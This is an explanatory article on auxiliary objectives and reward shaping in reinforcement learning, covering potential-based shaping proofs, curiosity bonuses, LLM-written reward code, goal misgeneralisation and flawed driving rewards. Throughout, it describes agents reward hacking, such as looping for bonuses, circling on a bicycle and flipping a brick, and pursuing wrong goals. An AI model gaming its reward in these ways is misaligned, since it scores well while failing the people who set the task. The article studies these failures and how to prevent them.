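# Auxiliary training objectives designed by machines and by engineers: saved effort and the risk of wrong intermediate goals

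## What auxiliary objectives are and who decides them

In machine learning, an auxiliary objective, or intermediate goal, is an extra goal that a system trains on because progress towards it should help with the main objective, the goal that people care about. For example, a warehouse robot that has to stack crates may earn some credit during training just for gripping one. Engineers have traditionally chosen these goals by hand, based on their understanding of the task. Search procedures, question-answering models and large language models (neural networks that generate text and computer code) can now generate them, and some researchers claim that no engineer needs to take part.

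Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The learner is usually called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action according to a rule called its policy. The environment then changes, and a reward function, typically a short piece of code, returns a number called the reward for that step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states that the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum is "expected" because what happens after each action depends partly on chance.

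Most versions of this sum give less weight to rewards that come later. The result is the return, which Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2022), in *Auxiliary Task Discovery Through Generate-and-Test*, define from step t onwards as

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If the only reward in an attempt is a 1 that follows the fiftieth action, the return from the start is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, with γ = 0.99, but less than 0.006 with γ = 0.9. This is why *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an agent as more far-sighted the closer γ is to 1. Discounting also favours speed without a separate reward for it, because at γ = 0.99 the same reward after a hundred actions gives a return of only 0.37.

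### A reward that rarely comes

*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot instructed to put a red ball next to a blue box. Its experiments use a simulated grid world that *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced. The agent receives the text of the instruction and a view of the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. It can move, open doors, and pick up and drop objects. In the hardest level, the objects may lie anywhere in a maze of nine rooms, and the agent may have to find a key and unlock a door even though the instruction mentions neither. A program called the verifier checks whether the agent has carried out the instruction.

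Suppose the reward is 1 when the verifier confirms success and 0 at every other moment. This is called a sparse reward, and its advantage is that it rewards only the result. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and to earn any reward it has to find the ball, pick it up, reach the box and put the ball down beside it. If, for example, each stage has a one in ten chance of happening by luck once the previous stage is complete, then one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The other 9,999 all return zero, whether the agent carried the ball to within two cells of the box or spent the whole time facing a wall, so training has no basis for preferring the near miss.

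Even when an attempt succeeds by luck, the agent receives only a single 1 after perhaps fifty actions, with no indication of which actions mattered. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) treats sparsity, delay and coarseness as separate problems with a reward. A coarse reward grades a whole attempt without identifying its good and bad parts. Training then takes a lot of data. In 2018, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wrote that the deep learning methods then used for following instructions needed millions of queries to the reward function or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations.

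### Extra rewards and extra tasks

An obvious remedy is to reward the robot for partial progress. A shaping reward is an auxiliary objective that gives extra reward for steps that someone thinks lead toward the main objective. The robot might receive 0.1 for picking up the ball and another 0.1 for carrying it to the box. Under the odds assumed above, it would then receive some reward about once in a hundred attempts instead of once in ten thousand. In Bahrpeyma's notation, the task has a reward R, the designer adds a term F, and the agent trains on R + F while people still judge it on R alone. Only some forms of F provably leave the set of best policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance.

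The makers of robotics benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing methods) write many auxiliary objectives by hand. *RDA* (2026) uses two such benchmarks and describes their "dense" rewards, which give feedback during a task as well as at the end. ManiSkill's rewards typically combine a distance term with a success bonus. HumanoidBench's tasks involve simulated humanoid robots, and its rewards include object tracking, balance penalties, and closeness to the goal.

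An auxiliary task is an additional prediction or control problem for the same neural network that chooses the actions, and it leaves the reward for those actions unchanged. The network computes features, which are internal quantities that might come to represent, say, a red object ahead and to the left. Both the policy and the auxiliary task use these features. If the network also has to predict what the robot will see after a left turn, it can learn something from each of the 9,999 failures.

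Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built an agent named UNREAL on this principle. Besides learning to act, its network learns how to change the pixels in each region of the image as much as possible. It also learns to predict the reward in the next frame from three recent frames. Because rewarding moments are rare, the researchers train this prediction on equal numbers of rewarding and unrewarding moments. Training the agent's estimates of future reward on the same skewed data could distort them, but the reward predictor is used only to form features, so the researchers could skew its data freely.

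Training adjusts the network so as to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. With auxiliary tasks the loss has several parts:

L_total = L_main + Σ λ_i L_aux,i

L_main is the loss for the main objective, L_aux,i is the loss on auxiliary task i, and λ_i is the weight of that task. If the main loss is 2 and a single auxiliary loss is 5, the auxiliary task contributes a fifth of the total loss at a weight of 0.1 and more than two thirds at a weight of 1. The network's updates depend on the slope of each term rather than its size, but the weight scales the slope too. A shaping reward needs no separate term in this formula because it changes the rewards from which training computes L_main.

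An auxiliary task can misdirect an agent without ever rewarding it, because the task shapes the features on which the policy depends. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that weighting UNREAL's pixel task too heavily would bias the features towards whatever changes the pixels most, and could indirectly lead the agent to seek out states full of random change.

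Besides these two kinds, there are other ways to make a sparse reward more informative. If the robot drops the red ball next to a green key, for instance, hindsight relabelling can score the attempt as though the key had been the target. Bahrpeyma counts this as reassigning the task's own signal, since it adds nothing new to the reward.

### Adding to the main objective or standing in for it

With a shaping reward or an auxiliary task, the main objective remains in the training signal, so the robot still receives a reward of 1 for putting the ball beside the box. Other methods replace the task reward with a substitute. Bahrpeyma uses the term "reward shaping" only when a term is added to the task reward, and treats replacement as a separate mechanism. Bahrpeyma makes this division for the purposes of the review and does not present it as standard usage. It is a sensible division because the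 standard results on policy invariance apply to a term added to R, and a substitute reward needs its own proof.

Much of the recent work with language models uses replacement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts fourteen such methods into a common benchmark and describes the loop they share. A language model receives a description of the task and often the environment's source code, but not the reference reward, which is the reward function that the benchmark's makers supply with the task. The model writes one or more reward functions as code, the system trains policies on them and scores the results, and the model revises the more successful code for another round. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that has to press a button. All eight passed an initial check, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time,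 and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

No policy in such a run learns directly from the main objective. The main objective affects the run only through the selection measure, which is the score, judge or test used to choose which candidates to keep. This measure can itself reflect the main objective only indirectly. During design, *RDA* uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to rate from sampled frames whether the robot completed the task, and never consults the benchmark's score.

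The task reward sometimes outweighs a bad shaping reward, because both are present throughout training. A substitute replaces the task reward during training, so if the selection measure doesn't detect a fault in it, nothing else in the procedure will.

### Four decisions

For any auxiliary objective, whether a shaping reward, an auxiliary task or a substitute, a person or a program has to decide what to aim for, when the aim counts as reached, how much reaching it is worth, and how to judge whether it helped. Carta and colleagues include versions of the first three in their list of what earlier methods left to experts. The fourth decision is also necessary, and the program by Rafiee and colleagues, which generates auxiliary tasks, includes a tester that decides which of them to keep.

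For the ball and the box, an engineer might choose the goal "reach the box with the ball". The engineer must then decide whether the robot has reached the box when it stands in the next cell, when it is two cells away, or as soon as the box comes into view. The extra reward could be 0.1 or 0.5, given once per attempt or at every arrival. To judge whether it helped, the engineer could train one robot with the extra reward and one without, then compare how often each completes the task after the same number of attempts. Deciding how to judge the reward is easy to forget, perhaps because it comes after the objective exists, but without it nobody can tell a useful intermediate goal from a harmful one.

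The table compares who or what makes each decision for a hand-written shaping reward, the search by Rafiee and colleagues, and a reward function from a language model.

| Decision | Hand-written shaping reward | Search for auxiliary tasks | Reward code from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to aim for | Engineer | Random choice of a state to reach | Language model |
| When it counts as reached | Engineer | Arrival at that state, a rule the researchers fixed | Language model |
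| How much it is worth | Engineer | −1 at every step, a value the researchers fixed | Language model |
| Whether it helped | Engineer, from the results | A formula the researchers wrote | The benchmark's score, or another model's rating |

"Engineer-designed" and "automatic" are therefore the ends of a range, and most methods lie between them. Rafiee and colleagues describe a similar range, from people building the auxiliary objectives to the network discovering what it needs from experience, with as little as possible built in. They add that the second approach sometimes only shifts the difficulty from designing objectives to designing the loss function and the order of the training tasks.

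Their experiments include a small piece of human work that the word "automatic" can hide. One test environment, a simulated pinball maze, originally gave a reward of 10,000 for reaching the goal. They replaced it with the −1 given for every other step, so that the main task and the generated tasks would be on a similar scale and need no extra setting to balance them. The choice is sensible and they explain it openly, but it is still a human decision about how much reaching the goal should be worth in this particular environment.

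Engineer intervention here means human effort specific to a task: choosing its intermediate goals, defining when the agent has met them, setting their reward, or judging the result. Writing a general algorithm also takes human effort, but that effort serves every task to which people apply the algorithm. The distinction matters more as the number of tasks grows. The artificial language of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions. No engineer could write intermediate goals for them one at a time, so either someone must devise rules that cover them all or a machine must generate the goals. Carta and colleagues claim that their method needs no engineer to design its auxiliary objectives. Readers can test this claim by checking who or what made each of the four decisions.

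### When the objective is wrong

Suppose an engineer adds a reward of 0.1 for each time the robot picks up the red ball. An attempt has no time limit and ends only when the ball is beside the box, which gives a reward of 1 as before. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stands next to the ball and repeatedly picks it up and drops it gets a return of about 5, while one that carries the ball straight to the box gets at most 1.1. The best policy under this reward never completes the task, because finishing at any later point would still give up further rewards worth about 5 for a single reward of 1.

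The engineer's reward is a misspecified objective, meaning that behaviour its designer did not want can satisfy it. The robot's behaviour is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a misspecified objective while failing to do what people intended. Misspecification exists before any training begins, but reward hacking appears only if the robot learns to exploit the flaw. A flawed reward may therefore look sound with a weak learner or over a short run. Once someone notices the problem here, the fix is simply to reward only the first pick-up.

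A selection measure may detect a faulty auxiliary reward that a person would otherwise have to notice. A count of completed tasks would give the ball-juggling robot zero, and the procedure would discard the reward that produced the juggling. But the measure can also be misspecified. If it checks only that the ball and box end up side by side, a real robot could pass by ramming the box across the room. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports policies that score highly on benchmarks through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. "Main objective" can therefore mean either what people intend or what the final score records, and the two can differ.

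The same work describes reward design as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from but poorly matched to the designer's intent, and rewards that match the intent but are too sparse to learn from. Finding a workable compromise usually takes laborious trial and error, and even experts get it wrong. Researchers jokingly call this process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Handing the decisions to a machine therefore raises the questions of how much of this labour it saves across all four decisions, and how the risk from wrong, unchecked intermediate goals compares with the risk from mistakes engineers already make by hand.

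## When a wrong intermediate goal changes the final behaviour

An auxiliary objective can affect the outcome of training by changing which policy is best, which experience the agent gathers, or which features the network learns. A shaping reward can change all three. An auxiliary task directly changes only the features, but an agent with different features will also behave differently and so gather different experience.

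An auxiliary objective is most dangerous when it changes which policy is best, because more training then makes the problem worse. A weak learner may still occasionally reach the goal by chance, while a strong learner finds the behaviour that the faulty reward favours and keeps to it. Unhelpful experience and unhelpful features are usually just wasteful, because the main objective still ranks the policies correctly and longer training can in principle make up the loss. However, a real robot can break something while it practises, and a run can stay stuck until the budget runs out. Unhelpful features can also do lasting harm. If a network never learns to tell a red ball from an orange one, no policy that relies on its features can reliably fetch the right ball.

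### When looping beats finishing

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 has reached a subgoal X, one step from the goal. It can step to the goal, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or step away from X and come back. With no other reward, finishing is worth 1 and looping forever is worth 0.

An engineer who wants to draw the agent towards X now adds a bonus of 0.25 for each return there. A loop takes two steps and the bonus follows the second, so one loop is worth 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Each later loop is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before it. The value of looping forever is therefore

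0.225 + 0.81 × 0.225 + 0.81² × 0.225 + … = 0.225 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.225 / 0.19 ≈ 1.18

Finishing immediately is still worth only 1. Looping once and then finishing is worth 0.225 + 0.81 = 1.035, and every further loop raises the total slightly, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

For a bonus of b, endless looping is worth γb / (1 − γ²). This is more than finishing is worth when b is greater than (1 − γ²)/γ, which is about 0.21 here. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.02, or a fiftieth of the reward for the goal. A smaller bonus can distract a more far-sighted agent because later bonuses count for more.

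In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### Credit that the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method starts from a potential, Φ, which is a function that assigns a number to each state according to how promising it seems. For a step from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

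F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward F when it enters a promising state and loses it when it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an F to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever value Φ the designer assigns to each state.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a path, with the usual discounting. For three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the sum is

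[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a path of T steps the result is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where F₀ is the shaping reward for the first step, F₁ for the second, and so on. If the attempt ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first term on the right disappears. If the attempt never ends, that term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that the potentials stay within fixed limits. Either way only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence it because s₀ is where it already stands. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

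In the looping example, let Φ(X) = 0.25 and let Φ be 0 everywhere else. Leaving X now gives a reward of −0.25, and returning gives 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. One loop is worth −0.25 + 0.9 × 0.225 = −0.0475, and endless looping is worth −0.0475/0.19 = −0.25. Finishing is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Both values are 0.25 lower than without shaping, so finishing is again worth 1 more than looping.

This shaping preserves the gaps between policies as well as their order, so a policy that is nearly best under the shaped reward is equally close to the best under the task reward, as Klassen notes. The sum also holds for every individual path. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) use this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* to extend the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

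The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose a pit beside X ends the attempt without reward, and someone carelessly gives it a potential of 1.5. Falling in is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.1, while reaching the goal is worth 0.75. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every attempt.

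The potential-based form is sufficient to preserve the best policies, and it is necessary in the sense that no other form guarantees this for someone who knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards. In a known task, other bonuses can be harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.2 for each return to X is not potential-based, but finishing remains the best choice because the bonus is below the threshold of 0.21. To rely on this, the engineer has to know the threshold, which depends on γ, the length of the loop and the size of the final reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

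### The same best policy can be harder to learn

The theorem compares policies that already exist. It doesn't cover how long training takes to find a good one, or whether a finite run will find one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes taking potentials from a language model, acknowledges that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by directing exploration away from useful places. It leaves open whether its own potentials speed up learning or slow it down.

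Many agents keep a table of Q-values, estimates of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial Q-values are raised or lowered according to the potential. In effect, shaping gives the agent an initial estimate of how good each state is. Enough experience will correct a wrong estimate, but until then the agent acts on it.

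The best potential for a state is its true value. In the looping example, X is worth 1, and the state next to it is worth 0.9 because the agent needs an extra step to get back. With these values as potentials, stepping to the goal gives a shaped reward of 1 − 1 = 0, and stepping away gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent can then find the better move by looking only one step ahead. Anyone who knew all these values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess, such as one based on the distance to the goal.

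Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the quality of the guess matters. In one of their two tasks, an agent has to cross a nine-by-nine grid from corner to corner, passing through the single gap in a line of lava. The attempt ends with no reward if the agent enters the lava or takes 324 steps without reaching the goal. Some agents received a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and others a potential based on the shortest walkable path. A third group received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance shrank, with no deduction when it grew, much as in the bicycle example. Each group had ten runs of three million steps. The table gives the results for agents that see a seven-by-seven patch of cells. "Early" means the first 500,000 training steps.

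| Extra reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early attempts that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Bonus without deduction | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

All ten runs with the one-sided bonus failed, as did another ten on the second task, where a wall replaces the lava. These agents moved in loops in almost every test attempt. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions per round trip, counting turns, and is worth up to about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Most runs with the straight-line potential learned the task. It uses the same distances but removes the credit when the agent moves away from the goal.

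The two potentials leave the same policies best, but they differed a good deal in how well agents learned. The shortest path leads through the gap, which agents without shaping had trouble finding, while the straight line often leads into the lava. The straight-line potential had a lower success rate than no extra reward, but with ten runs per group the difference could easily be chance. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was only just significant in this setting (p = 0.0499) and clearer when the agents saw a five-by-five patch (p = 0.007).

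The extra deaths occur because the theorem requires lava, which ends the attempt, to have a potential of 0. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. Halfway along the route, a step into lava therefore earns about 0.5 at once under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole attempt add up to the same total either way, so the best policy is unchanged and death is never the best choice. But an agent early in training has not learned this and reacts to the immediate 0.5. In a simulation these deaths only waste time. On a physical machine the same potential would more than double the number of early accidents.

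On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all the runs without shaping did learn. The researchers suspected a side effect of discounting. When the potential is negative, an agent that keeps bumping into a wall earns a small positive reward at each step. In the failed runs, attempts that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than successful ones (2.11 to 2.14). When the researchers raised all the potentials by a constant, which turned this reward into a small penalty, two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause remains uncertain. They treat the findings on deaths and loops as exploratory, and the experiments cover only two small tasks and one configuration of one learning algorithm. Still, the results show that policy invariance doesn't guarantee that a particular run will learn a useful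 policy.

### A guarantee relative to the given reward

Under the theorem, shaping does not change which policy is best, so it does not correct mistakes in the task reward. If ramming the box across the room is the quickest way to pass the verifier's check, it remains the best policy after shaping, and good shaping may help the agent discover it sooner.

*medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies from existing data, points out that policy invariance is desirable only if the base reward already defines ideal treatment. In this field, the base reward is mortality. Suppose one treatment leaves a patient healthy and another leaves the patient alive but permanently disabled. A reward that records only survival scores them equally. A potential-based bonus for better organ function would not change this, because it would cancel out over the course of treatment. Making the policy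 prefer the first treatment requires changing the main objective, which potential-based shaping rules out.

Research that uses benchmarks rarely runs into this difficulty. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies use benchmarks with predefined reward functions, whereas in real applications the choice of reward is a major factor in whether a project succeeds. On a benchmark, the supplied reward is correct by definition, so preserving it seems safe.

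Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem also does not cover generated rewards that replace the task reward. If an agent trained on F alone, the sum would telescope to a return of −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so no policy would be better than another.

Reward code from a language model generally has no potential-based structure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own generated rewards lack this structure and claims no guarantee for them. It also separates repeated bonuses, which can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish, from one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. One-time bonuses can't accumulate, but they can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the looping example, a single bonus of 0.25 for visiting a state one step off the route makes a detour worth 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06, so the agent goes there first and then finishes. It arrives two steps late,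 a far smaller loss than never arriving. Giving a bonus only once is therefore a simple precaution for an engineer who can't work out a potential, as long as collecting it doesn't put the goal out of reach.

### Bonuses that change or depend on the past

In the original theorem, Φ is fixed before training and depends only on the current state. Many newer bonuses don't fit this description. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential with the help of a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving it during training. A 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko covers this case. The terms still cancel if each potential in the sum is the one in force when the agent visits the state, so the guarantee holds even if the model's judgements are poor. Those judgements can still greatly affect how fast the agent learns.

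Curiosity bonuses, which researchers call intrinsic motivation, reward an agent for reaching situations that are new to it or that it predicts badly. They are harder to express in potential-based form because they depend on the agent's history. The same room is worth less on the hundredth visit than on the first. They can also change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues describe an agent that became "addicted" to a screen showing random images, which it could never learn to predict. They also report that a 2015 method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potential-based ones was flawed. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method protected only the first action of each attempt at a task, and that later actions could be wrong.

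The 2024 work presents a conversion called PBIM. The agent receives its curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step, when PBIM deducts the accumulated total. (EAGER, Carta and colleagues' method, also cancels its bonuses.) The deduction has to grow with time, or the agent could gain by postponing it. In an attempt with N steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of 1/γ^(N−1) on the last. After discounting, the bonuses and deductions then sum to zero over the whole attempt, as long as no bonus depends on the agent's future actions. GRM, a more general version, allows earlier deductions. In two small grid worlds, both methods kept agents from settling on worse policies and in some cases sped up training.

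With γ = 0.99, the deduction for that first bonus is about 2.7 in an attempt of 100 steps and about 23,000 in an attempt of 1,000 steps. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long attempts. The large deductions in long attempts kept the PBIM agent from ever scoring a point. GRM did best when it deducted each bonus after one step, which leaves little of the bonus to learn from, but it still scored below the ordinary curiosity bonus, which has no guarantee. The researchers also tested PIES, a method by Behboudian and colleagues that fades the bonus out during training. Agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

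The 2025 work therefore proposes a more selective correction called ADOPS. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. ADOPS changes a bonus only if it would make an action look better than the agent's current policy when the task reward alone makes it look worse, or the reverse. Total bonuses can then depend on what the agent does, which no potential-based method allows. The same work proves that some rewards of this kind preserve the best policies, but this guarantee has more conditions. The central proof assumes exact estimates of future reward, while real estimates are poor early in training. A variant therefore phases the correction in gradually, and it scored higher than the plain curiosity bonus over twenty runs each (p = 0.038).

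A designer can make almost any bonus policy-invariant, but in a game where the agent can barely learn without a bonus, the versions with the strictest guarantee removed most of the benefit. When exploration is that hard, it may be reasonable to accept a weaker guarantee and check the trained agent on the task reward alone.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even when the reward is correct and its shaping preserves every best policy, the trained agent can pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues described the classic cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation,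 in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely accompanied the reward in training.

The reward in CoinRun had no flaw, so this wasn't reward hacking. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same return on every training level, so the reward did not favour either policy. The policy invariance theorem does not prevent this failure, because it preserves the whole set of best policies, and both policies belonged to that set on the training levels. A shaping reward could even make the failure more likely while satisfying the theorem's conditions. For example, a potential based on the distance to the right-hand edge would leave both policies equally good in training, but would probably steer learning towards the one that ignores the coin.

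In another of their experiments, an agent received rewards for opening chests but not for collecting keys. Each chest required a key, and keys were scarce during training, so it always made sense to collect every key in sight. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, often before opening the remaining chests. It had learned the wrong intermediate goal from the structure of its training levels, so inspecting the reward code would not have revealed an error.

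*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a case in which an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The agent trained alongside an expert and learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it was losing reward.

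Varied training levels help because they separate the goal from whatever usually comes with it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure less common. When such levels are rare, however, they have little effect on the average return that ordinary training maximises. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve nearly the best possible average return and still have the wrong goal. They instead concentrated training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve, which are often the levels where the coin is somewhere unexpected. In grid worlds this made agents more robust, though it did not always find the policy that the theory calls for.

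## How engineers design intermediate goals and where they go wrong

An engineer who writes a reward by hand usually starts with a weighted sum. Each term x measures one aspect of the agent's behaviour, and its weight w sets how much that aspect counts:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The reward for a delivery robot might combine terms for progress towards the destination, energy used and number of collisions, with negative weights on the last two. The engineer trains an agent on this reward, watches what it does, changes a weight or adds a term, and trains again until the behaviour looks right. Researchers call this trial-and-error reward design.

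Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes the practice as common among experts.

An advantage of the procedure is that a person looks at the trained agent in every round. Its weakness is that one formula must both define the task and help a particular algorithm learn it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that a problem should not change to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept trial and error when the engineer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the task reward, or when the designer learns something about the goal from the agent's behaviour. If the delivery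 robot drives through flower beds, for example, the engineer may realise that the reward needs a term for damage.

### Faults that show up in behaviour

Watching the agent works well for finding a faulty reward term when the term produces odd behavior. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives the classic example. The agent was supposed to balance a bicycle and then ride to a goal, but it rode in circles because it received credit for moving toward the goal and no penalty for moving away. Circles of a certain radius are also very stable on a bicycle, so this path was easy to ride.

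In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent scored more by looping through three targets than by finishing the race. The problem was the points for hitting targets, which the game's designers had intended for human players, who normally also want to finish. The engineers had mistakenly treated the score as a measure of how well the agent raced.

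In 2017, a simulated robot arm at DeepMind was supposed to stack bricks, but it flipped a brick over because the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick. If a reward depends on the height of a brick's underside, for instance, turning the brick over raises that point much as lifting it would. DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

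An auxiliary objective can also be sensible in most settings and harmful in one. Roy designed auxiliary tasks to help teams of agents coordinate. One trains each agent to predict its teammate's actions and to be predictable in return. In an environment called Compromise, two agents are tied together, but each has its own landmark to reach and its own reward. When the pressure to be predictable was strong, one agent could neglect its landmark while the other dragged it around, since a passive partner is very easy to predict. Roy calls this objective an auxiliary task, but the predictability part acts directly on the choice of actions, so like a shaping reward it can change which policy is best.

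### Faults in published driving rewards

A fault is easy to notice when it makes a boat go round in circles, but harder to notice when the current agent doesn't exploit it. Knox and colleagues looked for faults of this second kind in 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, in most cases with help from the papers' authors, and devised eight sanity checks. The table gives the results.

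| Sanity check | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 studied closely mentioned a safety guarantee |
| Ranking that contradicts human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Excessive tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver causes |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No catastrophic ones; one paper reported a milder case |
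| Missing outcomes | No count |
| Outcomes counted twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | 8 of 8 author groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The shaping terms rewarded driving habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping to one lane or steering straight. These rules of thumb can fail. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the task reward. Without one, it is unclear which policies the shaping should preserve, so nobody can apply the policy invariance theorem. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some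 judgement, and Knox and colleagues did not include two arguable cases among the 13 papers.

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards the researchers could do the calculation for, seven gave the crash a higher return. The mistake is easy to make. For example, if a reward gives 1 for each kilometre and deducts 3 for a collision, a car that crashes after five kilometres earns 2, while the parked car earns 0.

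The two remaining rewards failed the check on risk. This check looks for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

G is the return from each outcome. Suppose that completing a ten-kilometre trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −99. Then p is 0.99, so driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes less than about once in 995 kilometres. The crash penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the value of a completed trip to require a million kilometres between crashes. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked at a crash rate 2,000 times what Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world standards should not apply to it.

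A possible defence of the low penalties is that an untrained agent would learn from a severe one to stay parked, and would learn nothing more. Knox and colleagues reply that training can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small penalty that the engineer raises to its proper value as the agent improves. Either way, the engineer must decide what the proper value is.

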